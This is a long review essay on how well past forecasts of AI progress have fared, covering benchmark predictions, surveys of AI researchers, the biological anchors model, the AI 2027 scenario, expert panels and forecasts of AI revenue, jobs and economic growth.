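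Cotra estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But if her probabilities were calibrated, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by the end of December. With four and a half months left, AI has done three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, which is close to that. Whether AI has done a task is in several cases a matter of opinion, and Cotra relied on two AI models to help her decide.

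Her forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. By March she had noticed that her median was too low, but the November figure of about 40 hours was still within her original range, near the upper end.

### The Millennium Prize problems

Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In LEAP's second survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027.

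On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working together proved that it can, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the result as settling one of the six Millennium Prize Problems that remained unsolved.

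Ten weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model, Claude. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude's role fits LEAP's wording about substantial help.

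The researchers' median date was about 30 years away, but the event happened after 21 months, one of the largest timing errors in the record. LEAP's experts look better because they gave probabilities. When an event happens, a 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.64, which is poor but not disastrous. A quarter of the experts had said 50% or more. Todd's 7% forecast has a Brier score of 0.86.

Even OpenAI had little warning. It started training the model on 28 August and set it to work on the open Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone else had solved two of them. Nobody at the company had picked out Navier–Stokes in advance, and they moved agents to it only after the system had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity.

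### Intervals that are too narrow

Overconfidence can sometimes be detected before the outcome is known. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what percentage of the other entrants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest, so readers could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving an interval of 0 to 100%. Carlini (2025) found that the intervals for this question were so narrow and scattered that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them.

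If errors follow a bell curve, 90% intervals that contain the truth only half the time should be about 2.4 times wider. Carlini's respondents needed to widen theirs by at least that much. He found overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to replace most workers and among those who thought it was a fad. The respondents were volunteers with no money at stake, so paid forecasters may do better.

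Murphy and colleagues combined the LEAP experts' distributions and found that 49% of the total variance came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. The combined distribution is therefore about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. An expert with no special reason to trust their own judgement over their colleagues' should widen their range by about the same factor.

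### How much of the error was bias

Two sets of one-year forecasts are complete enough to roughly divide their error into bias and spread. They are Hypermind's forecasts for 2022 on four benchmarks and the AI Digest survey's forecasts on the four benchmarks with percentage scores.

| Forecasts | Bias | Spread | Share of mean squared error due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2022 | 12 points too low | 16 points | 35% |
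| AI Digest, 2025 | 7 points too low | 10 points | 28% |

In both cases the forecasts were too low on average, but the spread of the errors was larger than the bias. Raising every forecast by the average error would have removed only about a third of the mean squared error. That figure is imprecise with samples of four, and a different choice of benchmarks could change it a good deal. The samples do show that forecast errors can fall mostly on one side and still vary widely.

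Forecasters underestimated AI progress more at longer lead times, but by widely varying amounts. AI scored 50% on MATH in under a quarter of the time Hypermind's forecasters expected, and passed 75% on FrontierMath in under a quarter of the time LEAP's experts expected. Cotra's milestones for 2026 took perhaps two-thirds to three-quarters of the expected time. The first Millennium problem took about a seventeenth of the time implied by the researchers' median date. The AI Digest forecasts needed hardly any correction. A forecaster in 2026 who wants to adjust for past underestimation would therefore move dates earlier, but has little basis for deciding how much earlier.

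### Whether forecasters learned

Some individual forecasters clearly improved. Steinhardt was surprised by the 2022 results but forecast the 2023 results well, and Todd improved after finding two specific mistakes. Groups have been slower to improve. At least one participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress, yet both groups in the tournament still gave low probabilities to what happened. LEAP's experts made forecasts that were too low in the summer of 2025 and again that winter, and by the following May a model had nearly reached their forecast for the end of the year.

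The superforecasters were well behind the experts on AI in the tournament, but they may be catching up. By spring 2026, their median forecast for when AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for LEAP's experts.

Forecasters who correct for past errors can still err in the other direction. Cotra's benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high for 2025 and too low for 2026, so no fixed adjustment would have improved both. The pace of progress had also changed in 2024, so people who had learned from the older record were partly misled.

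### How the choice of questions affects the record

Most of the underestimates concern benchmark scores. Forecasters often overestimated other things, such as research papers, computing power and public concern. The main exception was AI company revenue, which they underestimated. They also overestimated the result on one of Hypermind's four benchmarks, which measured resistance to deception. The record therefore shows that people underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks with clear right answers, rather than AI in general. Cotra acknowledges that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that this favours AI.

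The form of the questions also leads reviews that count errors before the deadlines to find too many underestimates. Many questions are about the best score reached by a certain date. Because a record score can never fall, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong years early, while one that is too high cannot be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd's review, Cotra's and the comparisons with LEAP's forecasts for 2030 therefore exaggerate how one-sided the errors are, although the FrontierMath forecast was still wrong by a wide margin.

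Whether forecasters have done badly with AI depends on the lead time. At one year, attentive forecasters have easily beaten a forecast of "no change" and have sometimes been very accurate. Some forecasts made five or more years ahead were badly wrong, but most have not yet come due. The next large group of questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament settles in 2030, eight years after people answered them, and will come much closer to testing ten-year forecasts.

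## Forecasts of when AI will match people

Reviewers can't yet score most forecasts of when AI will match human abilities in general, because it hasn't happened and most of the predicted dates are still ahead. But they can check the older forecasts whose dates have passed, score other predictions by some of the same forecasters whose outcomes are now known, and compare the different dates that many forecasters have each given over the years.

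### Ninety-five old predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) examines 95 predictions, dating back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction, from experts and non-experts alike, was that it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts' predictions varied widely and looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this because experts tend to judge well in fields where they soon learn whether they were right, while someone who predicts AI in 20 years has to wait decades to find out.

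Many of the 95 predictions came without probabilities, so the analysis can show that people disagreed but not how overconfident they were. It also provides little evidence about later methods, such as extrapolating compute.

A similar observation, known as Platt's Law after the writer Charles Platt, is that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggests that people choose 30 years for what it signals, since it is soon enough to interest an audience but late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired.

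### The surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid relying only on predictions that people chose to publish. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early survey, reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a group led by Katja Grace, which surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group's *FAQ* lists the 2024 results as still to come.

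In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%.

| Survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | Gap |
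|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two dates are so far apart. People asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and tried to name a job that machines would take over last. This may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although they were asked only about feasibility.

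Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. Half of the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance that AI could do every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

The answers are inconsistent in another way. Respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 2050, three years after they expected machines to be better than people at everything.

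The wording stayed almost the same between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it can't explain the 13-year shift. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. Oddly, the dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents apparently changed their minds much more about AI in general than about specific tasks.

Researchers had not always moved in that direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave AI an even chance of matching people by 2060, close to the 2016 result. But it also reports that people who had answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076 when asked again.

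### Scoring the researchers' nearer milestones

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and in 2023 two reviewers checked the forecasts so far. Alexander judged them "just right". The median dates had been too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only one result fell outside the experts' 90% range. The experts had expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it hadn't.

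The other review, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met, compared with about 9 implied by the experts' answers. It gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21 and called this fairly good. Lengthening all the predicted waiting times by half would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening them by a third would have worsened it to 0.29, so the forecasts showed no obvious bias towards dates that were too early or too late.

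The experts scored 0.21, the same as someone would have scored by giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that actually happened. That baseline uses hindsight, and the reviewer's practice of rounding probabilities down probably hurt the experts' score a little. Even so, the experts were about right on how many milestones AI would reach, but their knowledge of which ones barely improved their score.

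The reviewers also disagreed about what AI had achieved. Alexander was most impressed that the experts had predicted 2023 as the year AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay, which he counted as achieved that year. Rethink Priorities counted it as not achieved.

Alexander lost much of his admiration when he looked at the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions. By his count, nine milestones came earlier than the new median dates and none came later. Three of the nine had happened before the survey. For example, an AI program had beaten poker champions in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had put them four to ten years away.

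He suspects that the experts were expressing how hard each milestone felt rather than estimating a date. If they always translate "hard but not impossible" into about six years, then for something that happens in 2023, a forecast made in 2016 will be nearly right and one made in 2022 will be about five years too late. The answers partly fit this explanation. Over six years, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later, whereas it would have moved six years if the experts had kept giving the same number of years and not at all if they had kept giving the same date.

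Both reviews were done too early to include the largest errors. In 2016 the experts expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, so that forecast was still unsettled in 2023. After the Navier–Stokes proof of 2026, the forecast looks about 40 years too late.

### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report tried to replace such feelings with a calculation. The report is known as "biological anchors" because it takes its targets from biology. Besides the human brain, these include all the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations. GPT-3 had used about 10²³. Cotra weighted several such targets by plausibility and asked when developers would be able to afford them, using

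effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

If effective compute has to grow by a factor of G, and it grows g-fold each year, this will take log G ÷ log g years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the required growth at about twelve powers of ten. It reports that the assumptions of Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, came to 3.6-fold growth a year, while Epoch AI measured 10.7-fold growth.

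| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|
| 3.6 times, as assumed | 22 |
| 8.3 times, with only the algorithms corrected | 13 |
| 10.7 times, as measured | 12 |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, so she foresaw the boom in data centres. Her serious error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured improvement was about 200%. She also ignored the possibility that training runs would get longer, as they did, but this mattered less.

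Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate for general intelligence, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow test they can aim at. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

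When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Most of the error had therefore come from one poorly researched number. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, had complained that the report treated such numbers as fixed when it should have given them ranges. The report gave a less than 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour, and wider ranges would probably have raised that chance.

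It is too early to say that Cotra's median of around 2050 was wrong, because AGI by a demanding definition may still take that long. The forecast's inputs are known to contain errors, but even correct inputs would not prove that a trillionfold increase is enough, and the biological targets are still guesses.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a month-by-month story in which an invented company, OpenBrain, automates programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the companies race on and one in which they slow down. Co-author Eli Lifland said in an AXRP interview (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people something specific to examine, even if that particular story is unlikely.

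The year 2027 was the *modal* forecast in *AI 2027*, meaning the single most likely year, but many readers took it for the central estimate. The mode can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and smaller amounts to every later year. The modal year is 2027, but the chance reaches 50% only at the end of 2029. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians for AGI at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Several newspapers later compared the old modal year with a new median, and so overstated how much later the forecasts had become.

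The AI 2027 scenario includes enough numerical predictions to be partly graded. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted.

- On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, the authors predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion.
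- Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' forecasting model, or 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The 65% figure comes from averaging within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The people who wrote the predictions also chose the method and did the grading, though they published their working and used the least favorable of these figures as the headline.

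In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario, dropping some of the older predictions, and put progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work and concluded that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. This measure differs from the one behind the 65%, so the two results don't show that everything in the scenario is now ahead of schedule. They now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI that a company would rather rely on than its entire human research staff. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given such an AI an even chance of arriving before 2029.

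The newer forecasts will be harder to score because, since August, the group has made them on the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If a government does slow it down and the forecast date passes, nobody will be able to say whether the forecast would have come true.

### What LEAP's experts were asked

In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose monthly forecasts include some of the clearest misses on benchmarks, made forecasts about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. To qualify, the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

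Assuming that this would happen, the experts also forecast the year. Their median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts' dates leave out the 20% chance of no agreement this century. If we include it and treat the medians as one person's forecast, the probability of AGI is 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% around 2057.

The AI Futures Project's dates are about two decades earlier than LEAP's, and differences in definition explain little of the gap. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts were about 2029 and 2033 for AI at least as good as the *top* human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a more demanding level of ability than LEAP's, although LEAP adds conditions on price and availability.

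In an earlier LEAP question, experts considered slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the experts had instead been asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match. Predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is likewise different from giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning.

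Experts with different beliefs can give the same answer. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. Another expert gives rapid progress only a 10% chance but expects the panel to be less accurate, with shares of 80% and 20%, which also comes to 26%. Some respondents probably missed the distinction and gave their own probability of rapid progress.

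The institute corrected its report, which now describes the 23% as the expected share of panellists. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended asking about the panel on the grounds that it gives the organisers a result they can use to score and pay people. The AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so its answers are probabilities.

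Bouchard had first objected to the scenarios themselves. Even "slow" progress included AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher. Respondents could not choose near-stagnation, and the choices may have nudged them towards expecting a lot of progress. Murphy replied that the "best match" wording lets the slow scenario cover anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both objections seem to me fair criticisms of this one question, but they do not apply to the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores.

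### Testing forecasts by their revisions

Changes in a person's predicted date for AGI can show how good a forecaster they are long before AGI arrives, because a good forecaster's expected revision is zero. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to come in 2030 or 2050 has an average date of 2040. If next year's evidence settles which date is right, the estimate will move ten years earlier or later. Repeated moves in one direction are therefore a sign of bias, while large moves in both directions are a sign that the forecaster knew little to begin with.

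The rule holds exactly for averages, but most people publish medians. Distributions of AGI dates usually have a long tail of late years, so the average is later than the median. A good forecaster's median should therefore drift later on the whole as years pass without AGI. In the extreme case, someone who sees a constant 2.3% chance every year will always have a median 30 years away, so Platt's Law doesn't prove that forecasters are irrational. A series of medians that moves earlier is harder to justify.

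In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project's two lead forecasters each brought forward their median forecast for when AGI will arrive by about a year and a half (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
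| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The early entries are rough because Kokotajlo's figures for 2018 and early 2020 are reconstructions from probabilities he gave for 2040, and his November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", not AGI.

Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in total (one of the moves, to 2035 in mid-2024, is not in the table). If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five being earlier would have been 1 in 32. His explanation is consistent with bias. In 2021 he was deliberately discounting short forecasts because he thought that people who work on AI safety are inclined towards them. Kokotajlo's dates also moved steadily earlier at first, by about 43 years between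 2018 and 2022.

Both men then moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. These changes are much smaller than the previous ones, but so is the time remaining. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was five years away, and by April he had moved it a year and a half earlier. Their forecasts are not independent evidence, because the men work together and react to the same news.

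Forecasts from larger groups show a similar pattern in less detail. The Metaculus date for general AI has moved about 40 years earlier since 2020, while the AI Impacts dates barely moved for six years and then jumped by 13 years. The membership of both groups changed over time, however, so the test is weaker for them than for individuals. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 gave a 10% chance that AI would match people by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. For a forecast that wide, a 13-year jump is not surprising and doesn't by itself show that they had been using their information badly.

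The test can identify a past bias without showing how to correct the next forecast. By April 2025, Lifland had moved his date earlier five times, to 2031. Anyone who expected a sixth move in the same direction would have predicted a date before 2031, but by November he had moved it later, to 2035.

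## Forecasts of AI's economic and social effects

Even someone who knew the exact date of AGI would not know when wages, jobs or output would change. A new ability affects the economy only after a company builds a product around it, organisations adopt the product, and their work changes. The effects are not necessarily harder to foresee than the abilities, because a long delay can make the next few years easier to predict.

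### From a new ability to a changed economy

Surprises often come when a company turns an ability into a product. OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020 but took in only $28 million in 2022, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026). ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised its revenue to a yearly rate of $1 billion in 2023. Someone who studied GPT-3's abilities closely in 2021 would have had little reason to expect this growth, because few customers were paying to use them.

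Adoption usually takes longer, and some of the delay is predictable. Murphy and colleagues told LEAP's panel that new drugs had taken an average of 10.5 years to go from first human trials to US approval. A drug that AI discovers in 2026 is therefore unlikely to be on sale before the mid-2030s, even if AI models improve. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2027 and 25% in 2040. But a quarter of the experts put the 2040 share at 10% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more.

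Even after organisations adopt AI, the direction of its effect on jobs can be unclear. Automating some tasks makes others more valuable, so standard economic models don't predict whether employment will fall in the short run. The effects are also hard to identify afterwards. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish data show a similar fall, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it.

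National totals hide much of this uncertainty, because

growth in output = growth without AI + AI's contribution

Total output is easier to forecast than AI's abilities, because it changes slowly and little of it depends on AI so far, but AI's contribution to it may well be harder. If a forecaster expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth and it adds 0.3, the growth forecast is off by only 0.2 points, but the estimate of AI's effect is wrong by a factor of three. Among the estimates that Karger and colleagues review, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 points a year to productivity growth, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects 0.4 to 1.3 points in the countries most exposed to AI. The two use slightly different measures of productivity, but this can't explain a gap of 6 to 19 times.

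### Revenue in 2026

AI companies' revenue is one of the first economic effects that forecasters can check. The AI Digest survey underestimated it by nearly half for 2025, and most forecasts for 2026 were also too low.

| Forecast | Forecast revenue | Reported annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*, for the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
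| Anthropic's own aim for 2026 | Under $27 billion | $65 billion by the end of July |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own projections for 2027 | $85 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 |
| Todd, for the leading companies at the end of 2026 | $225 billion | Not yet settled |

Todd reports the first two comparisons. Anthropic's aim of nearly tripling its annualised revenue in 2026 comes from an October 2025 Reuters story cited in PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026). Its annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025. The Information called the two companies' combined projection for 2027 optimistic, but they passed it in the summer of 2026.

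Simple trend lines did better, but only for OpenAI. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, and described extending these trends as an aggressive way to forecast. OpenAI's revenue was about $21 billion at the start of the year, and its trend pointed to $43 billion by the end of July, close to the reported figure of over $40 billion. Anthropic's trend pointed to about $34 billion, roughly half the figure the company reached. Epoch AI had found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth was slowing. Raising both forecasts by the same factor would have made OpenAI's less accurate while improving Anthropic's, so the error was not just a uniform underestimate.

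The reported figures are uncertain too. Axios (2026) put the two companies' combined rate at about $120 billion in late July, while You and Bye gave $105 billion a month later. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may also have slowed during the year, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion may be too high, which would make it the exception in the table.

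### AI at work, on the power grid and as a companion

LEAP also asked how far AI would spread into daily life in the United States.

| Measure | Starting figure | Experts' median for 2030 | Experts' median for 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% | 18% | Not reported |
| Electricity used to train and run AI | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship or emotional support at least once a day | 6% | 15% | 30% |

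Only the first measure has a result so far. LEAP's experts expected AI to assist 4% of US work hours in 2025 and 8% in 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market question based on LEAP's. Todd reports that the share was 5.7% at the end of 2025.

The error may have come from the starting figure. The survey gave the experts a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, based on an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. The experts had forecast that the share would double from 2% in about a year, but if it started at 4.1%, it grew by only 39%. They may have underestimated how much people already used AI at work and overestimated how fast its use was growing.

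The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected a much lower share for 2030, 10.1%. If the 2025 result is right, the share would reach that level by rising less than one percentage point a year, slower than it has grown recently.

The target dates for the electricity and companionship forecasts have not arrived, and both forecasts will be hard to check. When LEAP asked about electricity, no official body reported how much AI used, so even the starting figure is the organisers' estimate. The economists' median forecast for 2030 was 4%, a little over half of LEAP's. The companionship figures rely on survey answers, and two people who have the same conversation with a chatbot may disagree about whether it was emotional support.

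### Growth, jobs and inequality

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants spent an average of about eight hours on the survey. They first forecast the US economy given everything they believed, then forecast it again under LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

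On average, the economists gave these scenarios chances of 39%, 47% and 14%. AI's programming ability may already exceed what the slow scenario describes. In that scenario, AI does half of all day-long freelance jobs, which roughly corresponds to a 50% time horizon of eight hours. METR's latest figure was about a working week. But freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and the scenarios also cover robots and creative writing.

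Every group's median forecast of economic growth for 2025 to 2029 was 2.4% or 2.5% a year, about the same as in the previous five years. The groups' forecasts for the middle of the century differed more. In the table, participation means the share of adults working or looking for work, which was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Growth in the rapid scenario | Participation in 2050 | Participation in the rapid scenario |
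|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists expected total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and equipment can't explain, to grow by 1.2% a year in 2025–29, or 2.0% in the rapid scenario. It had recently grown by about 1%. They expected the richest tenth of households to hold 75% of the country's wealth in 2050, up from 71% in 2023, or 80% in the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary of the study that this share was last that high in 1939.

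Even in the rapid scenario, then, the forecasts stay within the range of past American experience. To explain why, economists most often cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and power. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey may also have drawn people's answers towards past figures by displaying them prominently.

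The economists were less sure than their medians suggest. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave an 80% chance that growth in 2045–49 would be between 1% and 7% a year. To find out where the uncertainty came from, the researchers combined the economists' forecasts and split the variance (the square of the standard deviation):

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's central estimates

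Suppose one economist expects growth of 2%, another expects 3%, and each gives a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The average variance is 2.25 and the variance of the central estimates is 0.25, so disagreement accounts for 10% of the total variance. The researchers then split each part into uncertainty about which AI scenario would happen and uncertainty about what the economy would do within a scenario.

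| Source of variance among economists | Growth, 2025–29 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Each forecaster's own uncertainty therefore accounts for about 84% of the variance for growth and 60% for participation, compared with about half in LEAP's forecasts. LEAP asked about newer things, such as robotaxi rides, and experts may disagree more when there is little history to go on.

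The results contradict the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that people disagree about AI's economic future mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. These economists disagreed far more about the economy than about AI's capabilities. But the rapid scenario covers AI that is anywhere from slightly to vastly better than people, so two people who accept it may have very different levels of capability in mind. The method would then count their disagreement about AI as one about economics. The researchers also excluded 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the answers were inconsistent with one another.

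According to this analysis, knowing the AI scenario in advance would remove only about 5% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts. The remaining 95% is not a measure of how unpredictable AI's effect is, because recessions and wars would make growth hard to forecast even without AI. The standard deviation was already 1.36 points in the slow and moderate scenarios combined, compared with 1.98 in the rapid one.

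Forecasts of little effect on growth and employment have held up so far. Todd wrote in October 2026 that, as he and most other forecasters had expected, large effects had not appeared. Their accuracy is weak evidence of skill, because a forecast of "no change" would have done as well. Labor force participation had fallen to 62% by February 2026. If it kept falling at that pace, it would drop below 60% by the start of 2030, nearer to the economists' figure for the rapid scenario (about 59%) than to their main forecast of 61%. But retirement strongly affects participation, and 13 months is too short to attribute the fall to AI.

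The deadlines for bolder forecasts about jobs have not passed either. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median economist expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% in the rapid scenario. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of 4% or more.

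### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case for AI as a "normal" technology on slow adoption. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the adoption of those products and their spread through the economy. They argue that the later stages can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and working methods around electric motors. If AI follows the same process, its economic effects will also take decades, however fast its abilities improve, and earlier technologies are a reasonable guide to those effects.

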